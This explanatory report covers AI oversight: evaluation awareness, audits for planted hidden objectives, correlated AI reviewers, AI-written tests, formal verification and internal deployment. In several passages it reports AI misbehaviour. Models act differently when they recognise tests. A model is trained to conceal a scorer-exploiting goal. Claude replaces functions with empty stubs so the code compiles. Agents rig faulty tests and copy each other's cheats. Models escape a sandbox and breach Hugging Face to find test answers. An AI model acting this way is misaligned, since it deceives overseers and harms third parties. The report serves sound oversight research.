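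Anthropic's system cards from June 2026 describe the same tendency in newer models. Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading "significant, and not always verbalized". Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment, but Anthropic also found that it mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The better scores could come from better behavior or from better recognition of tests, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

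Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, although a model can recognize a test without changing its behavior.

This was also METR's main objection when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of the people using it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misalignment was "very low but not negligible". But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because evaluation awareness might have weakened their results. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

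METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but nobody has it at release. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. That same month, OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

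### Tests rebuilt from real conversations

OpenAI's main response to evaluation awareness is to build tests from real use, as Williams and colleagues did when they had GPT-5.4 continue users' earlier conversations. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of such simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. A model can't behave well only in simulations if it can't distinguish them from real conversations.

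Agents are harder to test this way because the files and websites they act on have changed since the original session, and letting an untested model repeat those actions could be dangerous. OpenAI therefore used another AI model to simulate the tools. Before releasing GPT-5.5 to its own staff as a coding agent, OpenAI ran it through simulations based on 120,000 sessions from employees' work with GPT-5.4. At first, simulated sessions fooled an AI judge only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator more information, including the code as it was during the original session and records of real tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. A more capable model might still notice differences that this judge missed.

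This is a strong reply for ordinary misbehavior. The method's typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and its evaluation-awareness results are much better than those of older tests. The reply is weaker for serious danger, which is often too rare to appear in a sample of conversations. For example, few employees' sessions contain an easy opportunity to steal a model's weights. A company that wants to know what an agent would do with such an opportunity usually has to invent one, which makes it easier for the agent to recognize the test. Some of the measurements also depend on models' written reasoning, which has the weaknesses Pachocki described.

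Outside testers also lack the companies' private conversations. When OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using its own recent data. Outsiders could therefore make useful but rougher forecasts for chatbots.

### Whether an audit would find a hidden flaw

If tests can miss misbehavior, training may have introduced a problem into a model without anyone noticing. An alignment audit is an open-ended search for such problems. Researchers test how well audits work by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether auditors find it.

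In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever the automated scorer used in training would rate highly, including exploiting the scorer's errors, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, much as a customer can, and did not find it.

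This suggests that access matters a great deal, though four teams are a very small sample. If one team had failed for reasons unrelated to access, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The result is more encouraging for a company that audits its own models than for outsiders, who often can't see the weights or training data.

Human teams couldn't investigate every version that automated research produces, so Anthropic also built AI auditors. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an agent that could talk to it and inspect patterns in its internal activity. The agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. A different agent, which held large numbers of conversations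 looking for anything odd, found seven of ten planted behaviors. Agents running on current models would probably do better than these 2025 versions, but the models that need auditing have improved too.

A clean audit is weaker evidence than these success rates may suggest. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and its audit finds 42% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw is still about 6%. If the audit found 90% of flaws, the chance would fall to about 1%. Repeating a weak audit helps less than it seems to, because the second attempt is likely to miss the same flaws.

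Planted flaws also differ from accidental ones. A team in such an exercise has good reason to keep looking, while a company whose model seems healthy has to decide when to stop. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of. An accidental flaw may be easier to find, because nobody trained the model to conceal it, or harder, because it shows up only faintly in many kinds of behavior.

Some evidence about accidental flaws comes from an automated audit that OpenAI ran on simulated conversations for several GPT-5 models after their release. The audit would have caught GPT-5.1 using its browser as a calculator, the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. That fault was fairly common, though, and OpenAI could not count flaws that both the audit and its later checks of real conversations had missed.

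Inspecting the training data beforehand can't replace these audits. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

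## When AI also writes the tests and reviews the code

Companies use AI to check ordinary code as well as models. The assumption that checks are independent is hardest to maintain here, because the checkers have to keep up with the coding agents without making the same mistakes.

### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts hold it back. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

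$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two hours to review, and AI cuts the writing to one hour. The whole change then takes three hours instead of ten, which is only 3.3 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the whole change would be only five times as fast.

A ten-person team with 400 working hours a week used to complete 40 such changes a week and spend two hours reviewing each one. With AI, writing a change takes one hour. If the team still reviews each change for two hours, it can complete 133 a week, with two-thirds of its time going to review. If it instead completes 320, eight times as many as before, it has only 15 minutes to review each one.

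Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. Checking each fix for half an hour would take one person ten weeks. Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review it. Many of its staff think Claude's code is already roughly as good.

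A company in this position can slow down, review less carefully or, like Anthropic, have AI do more of the reviewing.

### What an automated reviewer catches

Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, a finding about ordinary product quality. That would be a real gain, but it would not make up for a large increase in changes. If eight times as many bugs would otherwise reach users and the reviewer catches a third of them, users still encounter more than five times as many as before.

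The figure also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a company makes 800 changes a week, 16 of them harmful, and its reviewer flags a third of the harmful changes and a fifth of the harmless ones. Only about five of its 162 flags would be right. A reviewer that caught as many harmful changes but flagged only 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 13 flags, which people could easily check. Anthropic doesn't say which of these its reviewer is closer to.

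The company already knew about every bug in the analysis, because each had contributed to an incident. Bugs that nobody has noticed may also be harder for an AI reviewer to find, and agents may make kinds of mistakes that are rare in older code.

Anthropic ran a similar test on the caching bug in Claude Code, which had passed human and automated review. The bug involved several systems, so a reviewer who saw only part of the code could easily miss it. When given all the repositories needed to understand the change, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now letting its review tool read additional repositories.

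This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and Anthropic knew the change was faulty. It doesn't show how many sound changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged. Opus 4.7 also came out six days after Anthropic fixed the bug. Newer models will keep finding bugs that older ones missed, but they will also write the new code, and their own mistakes may be harder to find.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

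A company can add a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on how often they miss the same faults. If each reviewer misses a share *q* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss a fault if their errors are independent. The second is the covariance, which is how much more often they miss the same fault than they would if their errors were independent. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, 4% get past both when their errors are independent and 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

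Adding more reviewers with the same weakness hardly helps. In a simple model of correlation, all the reviewers succeed or fail together on a share *ρ* of faults and are independent on the rest. With *q* at 20%, the share that every reviewer misses is:

| Reviewers | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.02% |

In this model, no number of additional reviewers can bring the correlated group below 10%.

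Anthropic doesn't report this correlation for its reviewers, but research on other tasks suggests it could be substantial. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

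Using a reviewer from another company helps only a little. On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, other things being equal. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike. If a company upgrades both of its reviewers, each may therefore miss fewer faults, but the two may have a larger share of their misses in common.

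These percentages measure agreement on wrong answers, which is different from *ρ*, so they can't go straight into the formula. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer, or from mistakes in the answer key, which would count against all good models alike. The data also come from 2025 or earlier and don't include code review. Still, they give a company good reason to measure the correlation between its own reviewers before counting them as two separate checks.

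### AI judges

Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer, because the judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than the judge, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had answered incorrectly.

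Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether Claude Code sessions at the company succeed. The measured success rate on the most open-ended tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session may count as a success if the agent and the judge miss the same fault. Success also means the user didn't need to correct the agent, so the rate could rise partly because users check less.

These errors are unlikely to explain all of a 50-point rise. If Anthropic kept the same judge throughout, the judge may have underrated the newest models. The Claude judge in Anthropic's study of research detours didn't automatically favor Claude, since it usually picked the person's next step when that step had been strong. But this check can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the agent share.

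### Tests written by the author of the code

A test needs an input and an expected answer, and an author who has misunderstood the task can get the expected answer wrong. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of ten items or more, but an agent writes code that gives it only on orders of more than ten. A test with exactly ten items triggers the fault, but if the agent works out the expected answer from its own code, it will expect no discount and the faulty code will pass.

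AI-written tests often trigger a hard-to-find fault without detecting it, according to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had five models write short programs and tests for them, and collected 73,785 faulty programs. Almost any test could reveal the faults in 59% of these, so the researchers set them aside and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task, about 6,000 in all. Test suites chosen to exercise the code thoroughly triggered 32% to 39% of these faults but detected only 1% to 2%, mainly because the expected answers were wrong. When the models worked out the answers from the task description without seeing the code, detection improved by only about 6.6% on average.

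A team that tracks how much of its code the tests run could therefore see excellent coverage while the tests miss almost all of the difficult faults. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also describes a gap between coverage and fault detection.

Whether a model writes the tests before or after the code also matters. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) gave the same five models tasks for which the models had already written faulty programs. The models' tests found 25% of the faults when written before any code, but about 14% when written after the faulty code. A language model bases new text on the text it already has, so a mistake in the code can carry over into the tests. Asking the models to reason step by step did not prevent this.

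Writing the tests before the code is an easy improvement, but the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. A model that misreads a task when writing the tests may misread it again when writing the code. Both studies used small or older models on short programs, and the leading models would probably write better tests.

AI-written tests can also catch more bugs than human-written ones. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that AI-written tests detected 20 of 29 real bugs from Python projects, while existing human-written tests detected five. The AI had an advantage because it wrote its tests with relevant context from the project, while the human tests were for general use. The comparison also concerns tests written when a bug is fixed. Such tests help keep old bugs from returning, which is one aim of regression testing, but they don't necessarily find new ones.

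*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a simple way to reject useless tests. FrontierCode is a coding benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It runs an agent's new tests on the old, broken code, where they must fail. A test that passes there can't detect the fault it is meant to catch. This check doesn't prove that the fix is right, because a test with the wrong expected answer can also fail on the old code.

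### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers were not told which changes came from AI.

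The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so human review is inconsistent too. METR adjusted the AI results for this and still found that the maintainers would turn down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others didn't solve the problem or broke something else.

METR doesn't present this result as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt each, while human contributors can usually revise their work after feedback, and the newest model dated from September 2025. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. But the result shows how much a company can overestimate its code if it treats passing tests as proof that the code is ready.

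FrontierCode is meant to measure what maintainers look for in code. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and set conditions that would block a change. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A solution that breaks a blocking condition scores zero, and one that meets them all can still lose points for quality, so the share of acceptable solutions is at least as high as the score. A language model grades some of the code quality, so the scores may have the same errors as those from other AI judges.

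A task from the first version shows why tests alone aren't enough to judge code. The task was to write a function that would print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines will still go to the old place. A codebase can collect many such weaknesses while every change passes its tests.

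FrontierCode 2.0 also includes security patches and checks whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place fixes the same bug elsewhere. An agent that fixes only the reported security hole could pass a test for that hole and still leave the product open to the same attack by another route.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also come to share faults by seeing each other's work. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem whose tests included one wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed a test. The instructions forbade code written to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

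Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Later, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

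Results varied among other models. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another study in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid also tried an AI reviewer, another copy of Luna, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So a model can recognize cheating by copies of itself, at least when its job is to review the code. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. A company that counted only the cheats its reviewer caught would have missed that the cheating continued.

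Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In a separate experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated when the cheat they saw was labeled "accepted", compared with 20% when it had no label.

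The evidence on whether the habit of cheating lasts is mixed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task involved a test that honest code couldn't pass. Real projects contain such tests, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but most work can pass honestly, so cheating rates in a real company could be much lower. Still, testing agents one at a time would have put Luna's cheating rate at 7% and missed what it did in a team. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid hasn't tested that.

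### What AI review does well

A company that gives up AI review doesn't have enough people to read every change carefully. An automated reviewer can read every change without getting tired, and it sometimes finds what people have missed. While checking the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, one of Cognition's agents found a security flaw in code that an open-source project was already using. People confirmed the flaw, and Cognition told the maintainers.

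AI review also improves with each new model. A company can run its latest reviewer over all its old code, which would be too expensive with human reviewers. Most AI-written faults may not need an especially good reviewer, since almost any test could reveal 59% of those that Hamidi and colleagues collected.

Chan and colleagues give further reasons to think that automation could improve oversight. Agents leave extensive records of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept for themselves. Automating routine work could also give researchers more time to oversee agents, though a company might have them use it to make models more capable.

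AI review probably works best alongside human review, because people and models are likely to make different mistakes. Hamidi and colleagues found that artificial faults that resemble human programmers' mistakes don't resemble the mistakes AI makes. If a person and an AI reviewer each miss 20% of faults, and the correlation between their misses is 0.1, 5.6% of faults get past both, compared with 12% at a correlation of 0.5. A company with too few human reviewers could have them concentrate on code where a missed fault would do the most damage, such as the code that limits what agents can do. They would have to read the code itself, not just the AI reviewer's summary.

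### Measuring whether oversight keeps up

Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and they propose several ways to track it. One is to record how researchers spend their time. If the number of changes rises eightfold and the hours spent on review stay the same, each change gets, on average, an eighth as much review time. But hours don't measure how carefully people read. A company can also list the actions its agents may take without human approval and watch how quickly the list grows.

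A more direct method is to take a random sample of AI-written changes and record how people reviewed each one, whether it had a defect, how serious the defect was and when someone found it. The company can then compare defect rates at different levels of review. Risky changes usually get more review, so the company would have to adjust for risk, or careful review might appear to cause defects. Chan and colleagues expect this method to take more effort than the other measures of oversight they recommend to companies. They also warn that existing checks may be better at finding human errors than AI errors.

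A company can't reliably estimate its missed faults by comparing two reviewers' results. Suppose some code contains 100 faults and each reviewer finds 80. A standard method estimates the total by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of faults both reviewers found. If the reviewers are independent, they both find the same 64 faults, and the method correctly gives 100. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, they both find the same 72, and the method gives 89. Since the reviewers found 88 faults between them, the company will think it has missed one when it has missed 12.

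The company can avoid this problem by planting faults itself, because it then knows how many there are. For dangerous behavior, Chan and colleagues suggest telling a model to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses into code or manipulate evaluation results, then measuring how often the company's normal oversight catches it. These trials have to run in a controlled copy of the company's systems, which makes them less realistic, and they don't show whether a model would try any of this without being told to.

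Companies can also count real attempts by AI systems to subvert their work, but a low count could mean either good behavior or poor detection. Measuring how many of the planted attempts are caught helps to distinguish the two. If a company catches half of the attempts it plants and records ten real ones in a year, the true number is probably closer to twenty, or higher if real attempts are harder to notice than planted ones.

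## What verification tools can guarantee

When someone has written down exactly what the code should do, a computer can do much of the checking, and it matters less who wrote the code or how many changes arrive in a week. Without such a specification, reviewers have to rely on judgment. The claim that testing keeps releases under control is strongest for code that has an exact specification.

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that such tasks suit AI because, like many problems, they have a "generator–verifier gap", meaning that checking a solution is far easier than finding one. Anyone can check a finished sudoku by counting the numbers in each row, column and box, though solving it may take an hour. Many of Claude's most ambitious projects have relied on this gap, including work that turns mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

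### One function, four kinds of check

The available tools differ in how much they guarantee. Take a function that removes the minus sign from a whole number:

```
size(x: 32-bit integer) returns 32-bit integer
    if x < 0 then return -x
    otherwise return x
```

A type check guarantees the least. Before the program runs, the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the computer, checks that each function receives and returns the right kind of data. Suppose an agent writes a function that should remove the minus sign from a 32-bit integer. If the function returns the word "five" instead of the number 5, the compiler rejects it. But if it returns −5, the compiler accepts it, because −5 is also a 32-bit integer.

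A property-based test catches that mistake. The programmer states a property that should hold for every input, here that the result is never negative, and the computer tries thousands of random inputs. About half are negative, so the fault appears almost immediately. A version that always returns 0 would still pass, and the programmer would have to think of a second property to rule it out.

If the company already has a program it trusts, it can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. If the new version always returns 0, its output will differ whenever the old version returns anything else. This comparison also covers behavior that nobody wrote down, but any fault in the old program counts as correct.

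The function above has such a fault. A 32-bit integer can be as low as −2,147,483,648 but only as high as 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart. In several common languages, the computer returns the same negative number. If the old program does this too, the comparison finds no difference. A property-based test finds the fault only if it tries that one number, and a million random inputs have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it. Many testing tools deliberately try extreme values, but that wouldn't help find a fault at an ordinary number.

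Formal verification covers every input. The programmer states the property as a theorem, someone writes a proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the function and its proof take five lines:

```
def size (x : Int) : Int := if x < 0 then -x else x

theorem size_nonneg (x : Int) : 0 ≤ size x := by
  unfold size
  split <;> omega
```

The theorem is that `size x` is at least zero for every integer `x`. The proof replaces `size` with its definition, splits the problem into negative and non-negative numbers, and proves both cases with `omega`, a built-in procedure for arithmetic. A small core program checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, so the author can be an AI model.

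But this proof misses the fault, because Lean's `Int` represents the mathematical integers, which have no lowest value. The theorem is true for those integers but false for the ones the program uses. If the programmer uses Lean's 32-bit integers instead, nobody can complete the proof, and trying to do so leads to the one number for which the theorem is false.

A computer could also try all 4.3 billion inputs to this function in a few seconds. But a function of two such numbers has about 18 billion billion inputs. Trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years, while a proof can cover them in a few lines.

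### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and Claude Code depends on it. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how AI agents translated all of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He did much of the translation with an early version of Claude Fable 5.

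Sumner wanted stronger type checks. Zig programmers have to decide when to release memory, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because someone had released it too early, twice or never. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code that uses memory after releasing it, so the compiler could enforce what had depended on style and careful review. But about 27,000 of the new version's 780,000 lines are in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust relaxes some of these checks. Bun needs these blocks partly because it still uses libraries written in other languages.

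Up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once, translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with AI reviewers checking every change. Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers about a year. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones, which pass a type check but do nothing. Sumner noticed and told the AI reviewers to reject such workarounds.

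The team used Bun's existing tests to decide when the port was ready to merge. They had written the tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the tests worked unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, the suite ran about 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

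Even a suite this large covers only what its developers thought to check, and some of its tests check accidental behavior. One test passed only if Bun gave an error when reading data nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version failed because it used less memory and could read the data.

Sumner was confident enough to merge the port, but not yet to release it. The team then ran 11 rounds of AI security review and tested Bun's parsers, which read files in various formats, on 100 billion automatically generated inputs. Testing the parsers led to about 15 proposed fixes.

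By July, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a statement of what should be true at some point in a program. Zig always runs the code inside the assertion function that Bun used, but Rust's `debug_assert!` omits it from the version that users get. The code inside this assertion added a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it, so the updates worked in the team's debugging version but broke for some users.

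Another fault involved text stored in two-byte units. When a byte was left over at the end, the old program ignored it and the new one crashed. A property-based test with texts of random length would probably have found this. In a third case, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. That cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from Zig.

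Nineteen regressions in half a million lines is a very good result, especially since the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. But the count covers only faults found within two months of the merge. Few companies have a test suite like Bun's, and without it Sumner would have had no equally good reason to trust a million new lines.

### Replacing a system while people use it

GitHub used a more gradual method to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, led the work. He wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Over about 14 and a half weeks, agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust to replace the old TypeScript. The project cost about $120,000 and took roughly three weeks of Toub's time.

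Bun's port went in all at once, but GitHub's team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex. Gradual replacement makes a fault easier to trace, because only a few components have changed since the last release. The old program also served as a specification for the new one. Engineer's Codex argues that having such a specification makes rewrites especially suitable for agents, but warns that agents miss the old system's hidden behavior.

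InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team combined automated tests with human review of 128 pull requests, or proposed changes. That averages more than 6,000 lines of new code per pull request. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that no person read all 800,000 lines. People could review the design and the riskiest parts, but the team had to depend on automated checks for much of the code.

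Anthropic could rely less on existing tests when it rewrote its Messages API, the system through which customers and its own apps reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. But users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers, so passing the tests would not have been enough. Anthropic used the old API to check the new one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. It may even be right to preserve the old program's faults, because customers' software may depend on them.

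Other programmers can now use a similar method through an add-on for Claude Code, described in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026). The add-on runs the old and new programs on the same inputs, generates additional unusual cases, and plants faults in the code to see whether the tests catch them. It then labels the result "proven", "partly proven" or "not proven". "Proven" here means that the programs agreed on the inputs Claude tried, which guarantees much less than a proof in Lean. A manager who sees only the label could easily confuse the two.

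### A speed test with a fixed goal

Some AI research tasks can be checked automatically. One is speeding up a small training program, which Claude Mythos Preview made about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic gives each new model the same starting code and correctness checks. The model can try many ideas because no person has to judge them.

Eleven months before that result, Claude Opus 4 had made the code only about three times as fast on average. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speedups of real training, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. For example, reading data in batches might make a program ten times as fast if it previously read one item at a time, but it wouldn't speed up a program that already reads in batches, as a company's main training code probably does. Comparing the models is more informative, since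 they all started from the same code.

Tests also give only a limited guarantee about faster code. Faster code often does its arithmetic in a different order, which changes the rounding, so tests of numerical code usually have to allow small differences in the output. A difference that is harmless in a short run could matter in a training run that lasts for months. To find out, the company would have to train a model with each version of the code and compare the results, and that comparison would be as uncertain as any other evaluation.

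### What nobody can specify

A proof guarantees only what its theorem states. In the Lean example, the theorem was about the wrong kind of integer. A theorem can also leave out part of what the programmer wants. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. An agent could prove that a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. Someone who understands the program's purpose therefore has to read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the code. If an agent writes the specification, the program and the proof, this review may be the only independent check.

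Nobody can write an exact specification for "not sycophantic" or "helpful". A first attempt might be that the model must not agree with a user who is wrong. Turning that into a theorem would require an exact definition of "wrong" that covers business plans, medical worries and family arguments.

A company can specify a simpler requirement instead, but meeting it may not give the company what it wants. For example, a program can check Anthropic's instruction to keep the text between Claude Code's actions to 25 words. Claude could have met that limit every time and still been worse at programming, and Anthropic's broader evaluations suggested that its programming had got worse.

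Even with a perfect specification, someone would still have to prove that the model meets it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one. A proof can cover an enormous number of inputs by following the structure of the program. For example, the function `size` has two branches, so its proof has two cases. But a large language model computes each token from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows how to divide that calculation into cases such as "the user is mistaken" or "this request is dangerous".

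Researchers can prove narrow facts about small neural networks, for example that an image classifier will give the same answer if no pixel changes by more than a certain amount. No such method comes close to proving that a leading language model will never help someone build a weapon. Engineers could verify the code that multiplies a model's numbers together, but this would prove only that the arithmetic is right. Even a fully verified server would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery, because the model itself produced it.

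### Which parts of an AI product can be verified

But much of an AI product is ordinary software, and many of its requirements can be exact. Some of the faults in Claude and Claude Code violated such requirements.

| Part of the product | A requirement | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Code that picks the next token | It returns the most probable tokens | Proof, or comparison with a slower exact method |
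| Code that stores a session | Earlier reasoning is still there after an idle hour | Property-based test with random delays |
| Permissions | An agent can change files only in its own folder | Proof |
| Training data | No document contains a test question word for word | A search of every document |
| The model's answers | They are helpful, honest and safe | Evaluation on a sample |

Only the last requirement is too vague to check exactly, but the others also leave gaps. A search for exact copies of test questions won't find reworded ones. Code for storing sessions can keep all of a model's reasoning and still send it to the wrong server. A proof also assumes that the company runs the verified code and that the hardware and other software work as expected.

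AI agents can write the tests, comparisons and proofs that companies once considered too expensive, which makes it practical to verify more of this software. That would reduce ordinary faults and leave people more time to examine the model itself.

Verified permissions are the most valuable guarantee against dangerous behavior because they limit what an agent can do, whatever its intentions. An agent that recognizes a test can behave better while people watch, but this does not affect a proof about the code that confines it. But the proof has to cover every route the agent could take. For example, a proof that covers only file access does not stop an agent from sending data over the network.

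Permissions also can't rule out harm that an agent could do with the access its job requires. A company can prove that an agent has no way to delete the customer database. But if the agent's job is to delete old records from that database, the company can only test on a sample whether it picks the right ones.

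## Harm that happens before any release

An agent needs limits on its access from the first time it runs, which is usually long before customers can use it. A test at release comes too late if the agent has already broken into other people's computers, as several AI companies found in 2026.

### Months of use before launch

A new model's first users are usually the company's own staff. CSET held a workshop with people from leading AI companies and found that researchers often use new models to advance AI research before the public has them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says this period lasts weeks or months. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

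*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a company may configure a model differently for internal use than for public use, give it privileged access and use it for work where more is at stake. An internal agent might edit the code that trains the next model, while a customer's agent might edit the customer's own files. Outsiders can't see this internal work, so they can't complain about it as users did about Claude Code. By the time a model reaches its release gate, it may therefore have worked for months with more access and fewer safeguards than it will have after release.

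Internal use also happens on a huge scale. OpenAI's 2026 search for past misbehavior covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A failure that occurs once in 100 million runs would happen about ten times in every billion, but a release test of 10,000 runs would almost certainly miss it.

### An attack that began as a test

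In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated test environment, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had directed them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test.

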